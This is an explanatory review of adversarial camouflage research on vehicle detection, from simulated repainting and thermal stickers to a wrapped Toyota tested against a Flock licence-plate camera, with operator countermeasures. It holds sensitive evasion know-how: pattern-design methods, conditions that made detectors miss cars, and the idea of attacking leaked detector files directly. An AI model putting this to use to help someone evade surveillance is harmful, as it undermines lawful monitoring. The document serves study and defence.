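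Volunteers didn't rate a car with normal paint, so the survey can't show how close UYE came to looking ordinary. GPT-4o rated both, giving UYE 5.9 and the normal car 5.2. UYE probably scored higher because it had learned to produce patterns that score well on a network trained to imitate GPT-4o, not because it looked more natural than ordinary paint.

UYE's physical results were weak. On a toy truck covered in printed paper, its camouflage lowered GroundingDINO's AP50 from 0.92 to 0.80 but made the truck easier for YOLOv8 to detect than the plain one, raising AP50 from 0.74 to 0.84.

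### Repainting vehicles in photographs

The March 2026 method by Fang and colleagues edits vehicles in existing photographs. It uses Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, an added network that makes the generated image follow inputs such as a vehicle's outline. They first trained the model to repaint a vehicle in the style of a reference area while keeping the light and dark parts in place. They then trained it to make a detector classify the vehicle as background, penalising changes to the colours learned in the first stage.

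The reference area can be the vehicle's immediate surroundings or something common in that type of scene, such as trees in a car park. The second option is more practical for a moving car because the pattern doesn't have to change at every location.

The researchers tested the method on COCO and on LINZ, a collection of aerial photographs from New Zealand. The paper's headline figure, an AP50 reduction of more than 38%, is the smallest margin over two competing restyling methods. Compared with unedited photographs, AP50 fell by 69 to 87 percentage points on the detectors used for training, and by at least 47 points on others. On COCO, vision-language models' accuracy at identifying whether a vehicle was present fell from 88% to about 32%.

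The researchers showed participants three edited versions of a photograph, one from each method, and asked which vehicle best matched the style of the reference area. Participants chose the new method's version 53% of the time when the reference was the vehicle's surroundings and 85% of the time when it was an object typical of the scene. In a second survey, participants chose the vehicle that looked most natural, but only from images made with the new method and weaker versions of it. Neither survey included the unedited vehicle, so participants could have chosen a pattern that still looked odd.

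Restyling the vehicles without attacking the detector lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 on COCO from 86% to between 65% and 67%, while the full method lowered it to between 15% and 17%. The researchers showed how the vehicles looked without the style penalty but gave no AP50 for that version, so it is unclear how much the natural look weakens the attack.

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for material, viewpoint or a vehicle's 3D shape. It generates a new pattern for each photograph, so images of the same car from two cameras could produce different patterns for the same door. It also can't fully separate paint from shadow in a single picture, so the edited colours may not be the right ones to print.

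Their physical test avoided most of these difficulties. The researchers projected 15 edited images onto 3D-printed models in near-darkness and photographed the models from beside the projector. The pattern was therefore light instead of ink, and the camera was at almost exactly the angle the software had designed the pattern for.

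## 2020 to 2026: tests on full-size vehicles

Few researchers have tried their patterns on full-size cars, because film for a whole car is expensive, printing and installing it can take a week, and the light changes during outdoor photography. Scale models are still common. In May 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their multi-detector pattern on a 1:18 factory model, where it succeeded 66% to 73% of the time.

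Until 2026, tests on full-size cars covered only part of the body, as UPC did on its two real cars in 2020. Some of these tests also targeted overhead or thermal cameras.

### Screens that follow the camera

A patch on a car's door is not visible from behind the car. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues therefore mounted flat screens on the side and back of a Hyundai Elantra and changed the displayed patches as the camera moved. They computed patches for each range of viewing angles, with full access to the target detector, YOLOv2. A driver would need a sensor to locate the camera, but in the experiment the researchers switched the patches by hand.

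The researchers filmed the car from four metres away in an underground car park. YOLOv2 failed to report a car in up to 80% of frames taken over a quarter circle from the back of the car to its left side. This figure includes frames in which it reported a bus or truck instead. Patches designed to suppress those labels too had a success rate of 72%, and the detector mostly reported things like cakes and boats.

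Adding the second screen raised the best success rate from 43% to 74%, and it helped more consistently than switching between two sets of patches. Switching helped some versions of the attack when the camera was behind the car, but from the side it cut the best rate from 90% to 12%.

The attack also depended heavily on the test conditions:

| Change from the original test | Best success rate |
|---|---|
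| None | 80% |
| Fiat Tipo, similar in colour to the Elantra | 71% |
| Toyota Corolla, different colour | 51% |
| Outdoors in midday sun | 23% |
| YOLOv3 instead of YOLOv2 | 14% |
| Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN | No transfer |

Sunlight reflected off the screens and washed out the patches. The researchers didn't report how often YOLOv2 missed the car when the screens were off or showed ordinary pictures, so some of the 80% may be due to the large black screens themselves rather than the patches.

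### Roof patches filmed from above

A drone's camera mostly captures a car's roof, which is large and fairly flat. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed roof patches measuring 1.19 by 0.84 metres. They also laid three printed strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around a car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They had full access to the target detector, a YOLOv3 model fine-tuned on overhead photographs, and designed the patches using photographs of the same two locations where they filmed.

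The researchers divided the detector's average score with the patch by its average score without it. If a car without the patch scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.3 lowers the score to 0.27, so the detector misses the car. A ratio of 0.75 lowers it only to 0.68, so the detector still reports the car.

| Place and car | Roof patch, sun | Roof patch, shade | Roof patch, moving car | Ground strips, sun |
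|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Street, white | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| Car park, grey | 0.51 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, white | 0.75 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |

On the street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as digital ones. They lowered the score by 66% to 80%, compared with 71% when the researchers added the patch to image files. The car park results were less consistent, with reductions of 25% to 79% in print and 88% digitally. The ground strips were the best design for the street in the digital test, where they lowered the score by 81%, but the printed strips lowered it by only 57% and 25%.

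The researchers used random patterns as a control only in their digital tests. Placed on the roof, these patterns had 41% of the computed patch's effect in the street setting and 58% in the car park.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, revisit this experiment. Their table of physical results repeats the figures from Du and colleagues, citing them, so it is not an independent replication. They suggest that the ground strips did worse in reality because small placement errors change the strips' position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car.

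In their new digital tests, how well a random roof patch did against a computed one depended on the measure. The random patch lowered the detector's scores by 29% on average and the computed patch by 73%, so the random patch had 40% of the computed patch's effect. But the random patch cut average precision from 56% to 20%, and the computed patch cut it to 6%, so by that measure the random patch had 72% of the effect.

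Whether it helps to simulate weather when designing a patch also depends on the measure. Woo and Lee conclude that it doesn't help, because patches designed without it usually lowered scores more. But average precision was lower with the patches designed with it in all six comparisons.

### A desert test in which nothing worked

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attached printed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep Wrangler and filmed it in the California desert with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up. They ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

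Unlike those of Du and colleagues, these patches were meant to fill the patch area with false detections and draw the detector away from real objects nearby. Even if such a patch worked, it would be a poor way to hide the car carrying it. In the desert footage, the patches didn't produce the false detections.

The researchers suspected that the patches were the wrong size. They had designed some on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres across, about 40 times as wide as the printed patch. In one digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Close-up phone photographs of the prints produced false detections, so a simple printing fault is unlikely.

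Du and colleagues had kept their patches at roughly the right size while designing them, and they filmed from half the height or less. Those differences may explain much of the contrast, though the two studies also used different detectors and attacks.

### Which overhead patterns could someone make?

A pattern with thousands of colours needs a specialist printer and a skilled installer. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024) tested how well a pattern still works when it is easier to make. They tried limiting it to blocks about 15 centimetres wide, leaving the windows bare and using only five colours. They also tried changing the shape of the vehicle.

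All of these tests used synthetic images. The researchers designed the patterns with one renderer and checked them in Blender, a 3D graphics program that produces more realistic pictures. They calculated success as

$$\frac{\text{vehicles newly missed} - \text{vehicles newly found}}{\text{vehicles found before the change}}$$

which gives no credit for vehicles that the detector had already missed. The table shows averages over three detectors.

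| Design | Success in the design renderer | Success in Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted colours over the whole vehicle | 96% | 70% |
| Coarse blocks over the whole vehicle | 95% | 64% |
| Unrestricted colours, bare windows | 76% | 44% |
| Coarse blocks in five fixed colours, bare windows | 13% | 45% |
| Random blocks in five fixed colours over the whole vehicle | 3% | 20% |
| Changed body shape, original paint | 90% | 79% |

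Using coarse blocks reduced the camouflage's effect by only one to six percentage points. One likely reason is that each pixel in the overhead photographs covers 12.5 centimetres, so the camera would lose finer detail anyway. Leaving the windows bare reduced the effect by 20 to 26 points, but drivers can do little about that.

The five-colour pattern with bare windows was the easiest design to make because it could be assembled from plain coloured stickers. Its results are hard to interpret because it did much better in Blender than in the renderer used to design it. Changing the body shape worked well in both programs but required large deformations that would be expensive to build and awkward to drive with.

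The researchers used their own judgement to score each design for cost, installation and everyday use. They didn't build any of the designs.

### Aluminium stickers against thermal cameras

The strongest results on real cars came from thermal images. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used thin aluminium film, which has an emissivity of 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for a car's body. At the same temperature, the film therefore emits about an eighth as much heat radiation as the body, so its outline shows clearly in a thermal image.

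The researchers photographed a Mercedes-Benz A200L with a thermal camera and used the pictures to build a 3D model. They then computed the outlines and positions of five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. Each sticker took about 13 minutes to make and cost around 20 cents.

They tested the stickers on two real cars of the same model, one black and one white. They filmed each car with the computed stickers, with randomly shaped stickers and with none, and took 3,688 images from the videos. The target was Faster R-CNN, further trained on thermal street scenes and run at a confidence threshold of 0.6. The table shows how often it missed the car.

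| Test | No stickers | Random stickers | Computed stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.1% | 18.3% | 96.3% |
| 1:24 model car | 19.1% | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.7% | 6.2% | 91.5% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% |

With the engine running, random stickers had only 6% of the computed stickers' effect. This is much better evidence that computing the pattern matters than a comparison with a bare car alone. The computed stickers kept nearly all their simulated effect on the real cars, and worked better there than on the scale model.

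Several features of the test made success easier. The researchers had full access to the detector and fitted the design to the model of car they tested. The stickers needed only a contrast between metal and paint, not accurate colours. In simulation, the stickers fooled six unfamiliar detectors 73% to 96% of the time, but the researchers didn't test those detectors on the real cars.

The result provides little evidence about licence plate cameras, because their infrared images record reflected light, usually from a lamp, instead of the car's heat. The silver stickers would also be visible to a colour camera.

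### Wrapping a Peugeot 307

In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) covered a Peugeot 307 saloon in a computed pattern, leaving parts such as the windows, wheels and headlights bare. They printed the pattern on matte PVC film to reduce reflections. Theirs appears to be the first published test of how well full-body camouflage hides a real car from ordinary image detectors.

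The group had designed the pattern for an earlier study, on a different car model and against YOLOv3. To fit it to the Peugeot, they first matched the main panels of the two cars. For each panel, they converted positions on the old texture to positions on the new one with

$$u_t = D\,S\,u_s + t$$

where $u_s$ is the old position and $u_t$ the new one. $S$ stretches or shrinks the panel, $D$ rotates or mirrors it, and $t$ shifts it. Suppose a point on the old door is at (0.4, 0.5). If the new door needs the pattern stretched by 1.2 horizontally, shrunk to 0.9 vertically and shifted right by 0.1, the point moves to (0.58, 0.45).

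They then adjusted the size and angle of each panel's pattern separately. This left visible breaks where panels met, which they removed with Poisson blending, a technique that tries to preserve the differences between neighbouring pixels while making the colours agree at the edges. It keeps the local pattern largely intact but can change a panel's overall colour.

In the last major step, the researchers enlarged the available artwork, which was for a 1:24 model, so each pixel had to cover an area 24 times as wide and 24 times as high on the real car. They sharpened the enlarged image with SwinIR, a neural network for restoring pictures. SwinIR can add convincing detail, but it has no information about which details would fool a detector. Finally, they checked whether the printer could reproduce the colours.

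Each of these steps could have weakened the pattern. The researchers could have measured any loss by testing the adapted pattern on a simulated Peugeot before printing it, but they report no such test.

### Results in daylight

The researchers took 394 daytime photographs, some before wrapping the car and some after. They turned the car to face north, south, east and west, walked around it at two distances, and took more pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up. They tested six detectors trained on COCO, with no extra training on traffic images, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

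| Detector | AP50, bare | AP50, wrapped | Miss rate, bare | Miss rate, wrapped | Change in miss rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 98.80% | 94.06% | 3.87% | 17.00% | +13.13 |
| YOLOv8 | 98.67% | 95.93% | 4.66% | 10.50% | +5.84 |
| YOLO11 | 99.04% | 97.21% | 4.39% | 7.35% | +2.96 |
| RT-DETR | 99.50% | 98.43% | 0.00% | 2.50% | +2.50 |
| SSD | 99.50% | 98.50% | 14.10% | 12.70% | −1.40 |
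| Faster R-CNN | 97.40% | 92.00% | 13.60% | 10.40% | −3.20 |

The wrap had a clear effect only on YOLOv5, which still detected the wrapped car 83% of the time. It had less effect on the newer YOLO versions. SSD and Faster R-CNN detected the wrapped car slightly more often than the bare one.

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many photographs showed the wrapped car. If half did, and the photographs are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points for YOLOv5's increase and 5 points for those of YOLOv8 and YOLO11. YOLOv5's increase is well above its margin and YOLOv8's is just above, but YOLO11's increase and the decreases for SSD and Faster R-CNN are within theirs. RT-DETR's increase amounts to about five photographs. Photographs of one car from similar positions aren't independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

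Faster R-CNN had the largest fall in AP50 even though it missed fewer cars. This can happen because the wrap can lower the confidence of a correct box below that of some false ones while leaving it above the threshold of 0.25. In one example from the study, a detector's confidence in the wrapped car fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which would make no difference to most camera systems.

When the attack succeeded, the detector sometimes drew no box and sometimes labelled the car a vase, a skateboard or a suitcase. The researchers think the bare windows, wheels and headlights helped detectors recognise the car as some kind of vehicle.

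### How much effect was lost?

Di and colleagues also report results for three of the detectors in simulation and on a scale model. The table shows miss rates before and after adding the pattern.

| Detector | Simulation | Scale model | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.78% → 59.50% | 31.56% → 19.84% | 3.87% → 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.20% → 63.20% | 39.66% → 47.29% | 4.66% → 10.50% |
| RT-DETR | 13.09% → 63.27% | 32.78% → 62.78% | 0.00% → 2.50% |

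The pattern raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 30.7 percentage points in simulation and 13.1 on the real car, so the real wrap kept 43% of the simulated effect. For YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, the increase was 28.2 and 47.7 points smaller on the real car than in simulation, and the wrap kept 17% and 5% of the effect.

The different starting points complicate this comparison. YOLOv5 missed the bare car in 29% of simulated pictures but only 4% of real ones, so the pattern had fewer detections to prevent in simulation. Dividing each increase by the share of bare cars that the detector found adjusts for this. By this measure, the pattern removed 43% of YOLOv5's detections in simulation and 14% in reality, compared with 48% and 6% for YOLOv8, and 58% and 2.5% for RT-DETR. After the adjustment, an even larger share of the simulated effect disappeared in the real pictures.

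But the simulated pictures were also harder for the detectors, which may have made the pattern seem more effective. If a score drops by 0.16, a car that started at 0.90 stays far above the threshold, while a distant car that started at 0.35 falls to 0.19 and the detector misses it. A fair comparison would use real and simulated pictures in which the bare car is equally easy to find.

Results on the scale model predicted results on the real car poorly. The pattern worked well against RT-DETR on the scale model but had almost no effect at full size. Against YOLOv5, it made the model car easier to detect but the real car harder to detect. It still disrupted YOLOv5 on the model car by producing many wrong boxes, which lowered precision from 97% to 45%. The thermal stickers, by contrast, had been more successful on real cars than in scale-model tests.

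Di and colleagues attribute the loss to the adapted texture, changing light, printing and the detectors' robustness. Their experiment can't separate these causes. Poor transfer to unfamiliar detectors doesn't fully explain the loss, because the same detectors were much easier to fool in simulation.

### Evening and overhead photographs

The researchers took another 200 photographs of the wrapped car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of them, Faster R-CNN in 0.5% and SSD in none. They concluded that weaker light made the camouflage less effective, perhaps because the camera captured less of the pattern's fine detail.

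This is plausible, but the test included no evening photographs of the bare car. Faster R-CNN and SSD missed the wrapped car in the evening less often than the bare car in daylight, so something other than the pattern must have made the evening pictures easier, such as different distances or angles.

The scale-model test in *R-PGA* gives better evidence because it included a bare car in every kind of light. YOLOv3's AP50 for that car hardly changed, but all six camouflage patterns were less effective in low light than in normal light. With GRAC's pattern, for example, AP50 rose from 0.45 to 0.82.

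Di and colleagues also took 26 overhead photographs with a drone. In the published examples, YOLOv5 labelled the car a snowboard, Faster R-CNN a bottle, and YOLOv9 and DETR a cell phone. The researchers took this as a sign that the camouflage works especially well from above, where the patterned roof fills most of the view and the wheels are hidden.

The evidence for that is weak. They didn't report how often these errors occurred or how the detectors labelled the bare car from the same positions. Detectors trained on everyday photographs can do badly on views from above even without camouflage. In tests by Hartnett and colleagues, Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO scored almost zero on unaltered aerial photographs, though the cars in them were probably much smaller. Even if the wrap caused every error in the drone pictures, the detector still drew a box in the published examples, so an operator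 could look for boxes labelled "cell phone" on roads.

### What the Peugeot test may understate or overstate

The test has several weaknesses, and they don't all point in the same direction.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The pattern was for another car | Understates what a pattern fitted to the Peugeot could do |
| The artwork came from a 1:24 model | Understates what a pattern designed at full size could do |
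| The design detector was YOLOv3, from 2018 | Understates what designing on newer or more varied detectors could do |
| The confidence threshold was 0.25 | Understates misses in a system with a higher threshold |
| There was no ordinary wrap or random pattern | Overstates the computed pattern's own contribution |
| Wrong labels probably counted as misses | Overstates how often the car got no box |
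| The film was matte | May overstate how well a glossy wrap would work |
| The two sets of photographs were a week apart | Could do either |
| There was only one car and one wrap | Could do either |

The missing control matters most for judging the computed pattern. In simulated tests, random colours often produced about half the effect. If that were also true of the Peugeot, computing the pattern would account for only about 6 or 7 of YOLOv5's 13 points. The share could be quite different on a real car, as the random thermal stickers show. Measuring it would require wrapping the same car in random colours and photographing it from the same positions.

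The week between the two sets of photographs is a bigger problem for the small changes. A different sky or a slightly different camera position could easily shift a miss rate by two or three points, enough to hide a real effect on Faster R-CNN or create a false one on YOLO11. Photographing an identical bare Peugeot beside the wrapped one would have removed most of this uncertainty.

The result is hard to treat as an upper limit because the pattern did not match the car. Someone who scanned a Peugeot and designed a pattern for it, using YOLO11 as one of the detectors in the design process, might do considerably better. But an owner who adapts a published pattern to their own car would face the same losses in effectiveness as Di and colleagues.

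The Audi test by Lyu and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They designed their pattern for the kind of driving system they were attacking, and they calculated their success rates of 42% to 64% using only vehicles that the system had detected with normal paint.

The higher figures don't mean that the Audi was better hidden from an ordinary camera, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the system's 3D box overlapped the true one by less than half. If they measured that overlap on the ground, a box just over 60 centimetres to one side of a car 1.8 metres wide would count as a success. A roadside camera that only needs to record the car could tolerate a much larger error.

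## 2026: wrapped cars in front of police cameras, and how operators can respond

The researchers tested the wrapped Peugeot and Audi on software they had chosen and could run themselves. In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, announced that a wrapped Toyota had fooled a camera made by Flock, the ALPR company. A commercial system is harder to test than a downloaded detector because outsiders usually see only the result. What counts as fooling a commercial system also depends on what the camera records and how police search those records.

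### What a Flock camera records

*Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026), a post on Flock's company blog, says that besides the plate, a Flock camera records a vehicle's make, body type and colour, along with decals, bumper stickers, racks, toolboxes and temporary plates. beSpacific, a research blog, quotes the technology site ZDNET, which adds damage, aftermarket wheels and direction of travel. It also says the cameras take roughly six to 12 still images of each passing vehicle.

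The software also records when a vehicle has no plate. Hiding the plate therefore gives investigators another detail to search for, and it leaves the rest of the car visible, as Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras* points out.

Police can search these records in plain language with Flock's FreeForm tool. Flock Safety's *The Future of Investigations* (2025) gives "blue SUV with a racing stripe" as an example. 404 Media, which reviewed data on actual searches, reports that officers can look for a vehicle across many states at once and also use FreeForm to look for people. The tool can also run continuously, and Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises alerts on relevant matches, so an officer who knows about an unusual wrap might not have to keep searching for it.

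Flock has also offered a search that starts from a picture, its closest product to the re-ID models that researchers study. Government Technology quotes the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, on a Texas police force that uploaded a side view of a car from another camera and quickly narrowed the results to one vehicle. This success story comes from the company itself, and there are no published rank-1 or mAP figures to compare with it. Motorola Solutions also sells a tool that can search without a plate, using descriptions such as "pickup truck with a ladder rack".

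Flock also offers an alert for plates that its cameras have seen on more than one vehicle in the past 30 days, which it designed to catch stolen plates. A car that changes from silver to a multicoloured pattern but keeps its plate might set off this alert, depending on how the software decides that two vehicles are different. Another function finds vehicles that travel together, according to a report on a 2024 company presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026). If a wrapped car regularly follows an ordinary one, investigators can use records of the ordinary car to work out where to look for the wrapped one.

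Lieberman says Flock's network handles more than 20 billion vehicle reads a month. She puts the capture rate at over 99% in clear and rainy weather and over 98% at dawn and dusk, and plate-text accuracy at over 96%. She gives no figure for night. At least one customer has reported much lower accuracy. According to Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms*, Roseville, California, said its cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. The 96% and 29% figures may not measure the same thing, since a company can leave out plates that its software never tried to read.

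### noRecognition and its 31 million tests

Swearingen, who founded the security company SIXCYBER, spent about a year on a project called noRecognition at his home in Kansas City. He described it to the news site TechCrunch, and much of the later coverage drew on its 9 August report. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he first tried to defeat open-source detectors one at a time. He then built a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error, to generate the patterns.

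The model makes a pattern and runs detection software on an object covered with it. If the software still identifies the object, the model changes the pattern and repeats the test. In 2020, Wu and colleagues used a similar cycle to search for one good mosaic pattern. Swearingen's model is instead meant to get better at producing new patterns, and he says it now makes one every minute.

The 31 million tests were runs of this software. They measure how long the search was, but not how well a printed pattern works on a road. A longer search can also fit a pattern more closely to the quirks of the detectors it is tested against, so the number of tests is weak evidence that the pattern will work against other detectors.

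Swearingen told TechCrunch that his model had produced patterns that defeat all 11 of the open-source algorithms he tested. This could mean that one pattern defeats all 11 or that each algorithm has a pattern that defeats it. The second reading seems more likely, because he says in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that beating a single model is "a solved problem for me" and that he is now looking for one pattern that works on many models at once. If that reading is right, he hadn't fully solved transfer even among the models he could run.

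Fast Company doesn't name the 11 models. TechSpot says they include software used in systems "associated with" Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. That connection is loose, because a company can start from an open-source detector and train it further on its own pictures, and the retrained detector may react differently to the same pattern.

Flock appears to train on its own footage. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI* describes training material that Flock accidentally exposed, with instructions for workers in the Philippines on categorising pictures of vehicles and people. An attack that works on detectors trained on COCO may therefore fail on Flock's software.

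### The wrapped Yaris

Swearingen presented the project at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas, on 7 August 2026. He and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a noRecognition pattern and taken it past one of Flock's cameras. He told TechCrunch that the test had proved the pattern effective.

The first reports described a car that the camera recorded but the software didn't recognise. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* says the camera "apparently failed to classify it" and notes that this was a single test with no published video. Bitdefender, a security company, went further on its blog and listed licence-plate logging among the functions that fail. But a system that detects plates separately could still read the plate of a car it failed to classify, and the reports of the demonstration give no result for plate reading.

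Donut Media's video came out around the start of September and made the result look weaker. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* describes three versions of the car:

| Yaris | What the camera did | Confidence that it was a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No wrap | Detected it | Over 90% |
| Body wrapped, windows bare | Detected it | No figure given |
| Body and windows wrapped | Did not trigger | No figure given |

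At times, the body wrap seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

The September video may show the same test reported in August, when TechSpot wrote that Donut Media would release video of it in the coming weeks. If so, the early reports left out the most important condition, which was that the wrap worked only on a car that nobody could safely drive.

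The August and September accounts also describe different failures. If a camera takes a picture but its software doesn't recognise the car, an operator can still look at the picture or run better software on it until the picture is deleted, which Flock does after 30 days by default. If the camera never triggers, there may be no picture to examine.

The miss with covered windows probably wasn't due to chance. By Flock's figures, its cameras miss fewer than 1% of vehicles in clear weather, and this camera had detected the same car twice under otherwise similar conditions. But the test doesn't show that the computed pattern caused the miss. Windows help detectors recognise a car, and leaving them bare weakened the patterns in the overhead simulations by Yeghiazaryan and colleagues. Covering the Yaris's windows with plain film might have been enough to prevent detection. The team could have checked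 this by wrapping the same car in a single colour, windows included.

The number of passes matters too. If a pattern hides a car with probability $p$ on each pass, and the passes are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $p^n$. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success shows only that $p$ is above 0.05, so the pattern could still fail nearly every time. Ten successes out of ten would put $p$ above 0.74, and 30 out of 30 would put it above 0.90. Carscoops doesn't report the number of passes, and says only that the wrap can fool the camera "at times".

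The article also says that Flock's cameras use details such as a car's wheels and heat signature. The wheels are a plausible cue, since Di and colleagues suspected that the bare wheels and windows gave away their Peugeot. The heat claim is harder to assess because infrared plate cameras normally record reflected light rather than heat. It might refer to a motion sensor that reacts to warm objects, which would be separate from the image detector.

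Neither Carscoops article includes a comment from Flock, and the company doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the test. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication.

### What a 75% threshold would mean

Swearingen says that a Flock camera saves a photo only if it detects a car with at least 75% confidence. This figure comes from him, not from Flock. If it is right, the camera is much easier to fool than the detectors in most academic tests.

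In one photograph of the Peugeot, the wrap lowered a detector's score from 0.90 to 0.74. Di and colleagues used a threshold of 0.25, so the car still counted as detected. With a threshold of 0.75, it would have counted as missed.

The difference is larger than it looks. Many detectors calculate a raw output $z$ and convert it to a score with

$$s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Scores of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.25 correspond to $z$ values of 2.20, 1.10 and −1.10. A pattern therefore has to lower $z$ by 1.10 to bring a car's score from 0.90 down to a threshold of 0.75, and by three times as much, 3.30, to bring it down to a threshold of 0.25. A wrap could keep a car from being detected by a camera with a high threshold and still fail in a study that uses a low one.

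But we can't use the Peugeot result to predict what a Flock camera would do, because scores from different models aren't directly comparable. Suppose a second detector's raw outputs, before they are converted to scores, are always twice those of the first. It ranks every box in the same order and has the same AP50, but a picture that scores 0.74 on the first detector scores 0.89 on the second. At a threshold of 0.75, the first would miss the car and the second would report it. The Yaris's "over 90 percent" and the Peugeot's 0.90 may therefore leave quite different margins before a detector misses the car.

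An operator could respond by lowering the threshold, which takes no retraining, but the cameras would then take more pictures of shadows and other things that aren't cars. These pictures use storage and power, and at least some of Flock's cameras run on solar equipment, according to TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026). A lower threshold also wouldn't help much if the pattern had pushed the score close to zero. Donut Media's test doesn't show whether that happened, because there is no reported score for the car with covered windows.

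### From open models to closed products

Research on traffic signs provides better evidence about commercial systems. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, NDSS 2025) tested attacks from the academic literature on the sign-recognition systems in cars on sale to the public. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but they didn't generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than the earlier research had suggested.

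One likely reason was that once many of the commercial systems recognise a sign, they keep that result for the sign's location, even if later frames don't show the sign clearly. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work continuously as the car approaches, while one that makes a false sign appear may need to succeed only briefly. Tests that score each picture separately don't measure this difference.

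A wrapped car has the harder of these two tasks. If an ALPR keeps a record as soon as one frame gives a confident detection, the pattern has to work in every frame. The comparison is limited because a traffic sign, unlike a car, is small and flat. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt that success on 11 downloaded detectors predicts success on a product. The Yaris test is consistent with that doubt, since Swearingen's patterns had beaten every model he tried, but one of them failed against a Flock camera when used on a real car.

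Cox (2026) reports in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* that, in September 2026, hackers took down one of those cameras from above a road, copied nearly all its data and gave the files to journalists. According to TechSpot, the data contained 27,321 video clips and 1.6 million images. If the files include the vehicle detector, anyone who has them could inspect it and design a pattern against it directly, without relying on transfer from another model. Flock could replace the detector, but a small update might leave many of the same weaknesses.

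### Training on camouflaged cars

An operator can also make the detector itself harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by showing the detector patterned cars, correctly labelled, while it learns. In its full form, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\mathcal{V}}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{P}} L\big(\theta;\,R(T,v)\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the detector's internal weights and $L$ is its error on a picture of a car with texture $T$ under conditions $v$. The inner step looks for the pattern that causes the largest error. The outer step adjusts the detector to reduce that error, and the two steps alternate. This is expensive, because finding one good pattern can take thousands of updates, so developers often use a fixed collection of patterns or stop each search early.

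A detector trained on a fixed collection of adversarial patterns may learn to recognise those patterns but remain vulnerable to others. The re-ID retraining experiment by Bai and colleagues does not settle whether this happens, because they computed the test images against the network before it was retrained.

Even simple training might help against car wraps. An operator could add images of cars in random colours to the training data, as Wu and colleagues suggested in 2020, along with images of cars in loud commercial designs. In several simulated tests, random colours produced about half the effect of a computed pattern. If training removed that half, many patterns would no longer push a car below the threshold. There is still no measured result for full-size wrapped cars.

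Flock already pays people to label its footage, so it seems well placed to try this. It would also have to check that the new training didn't make the detector worse on ordinary traffic. At 20 billion reads a month, raising the miss rate by 0.1 percentage points would mean 20 million more missed vehicles a month, probably far more than the number of adversarial wraps on the road.

### Flagging odd patterns

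Operators can also train a detector to recognise the pattern as a separate class of object. Ji, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial YOLO*, added a "patch" class to YOLOv2 and trained it on pictures of people with computed patches. Under white-box patch attacks, average precision for people was 80.3%, compared with 33.9% for ordinary YOLOv2. On normal pictures, mAP fell by only 0.7 percentage points.

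That is a large gain for a small drawback, but the patches covered only part of a person. A full-body wrap leaves fewer ordinary surfaces for the detector to use, and its design can vary more than a patch's. No comparable figure appears to exist for wrapped cars.

Operators could catch some mislabelled cars without adding a new class to the detector. Detectors sometimes labelled the wrapped Peugeot a vase. A simple rule could keep every picture in which a car-sized object moves at traffic speed, such as 50 kilometres an hour, whatever label the detector gives it. The rule wouldn't catch a car if the detector draws no box around it.

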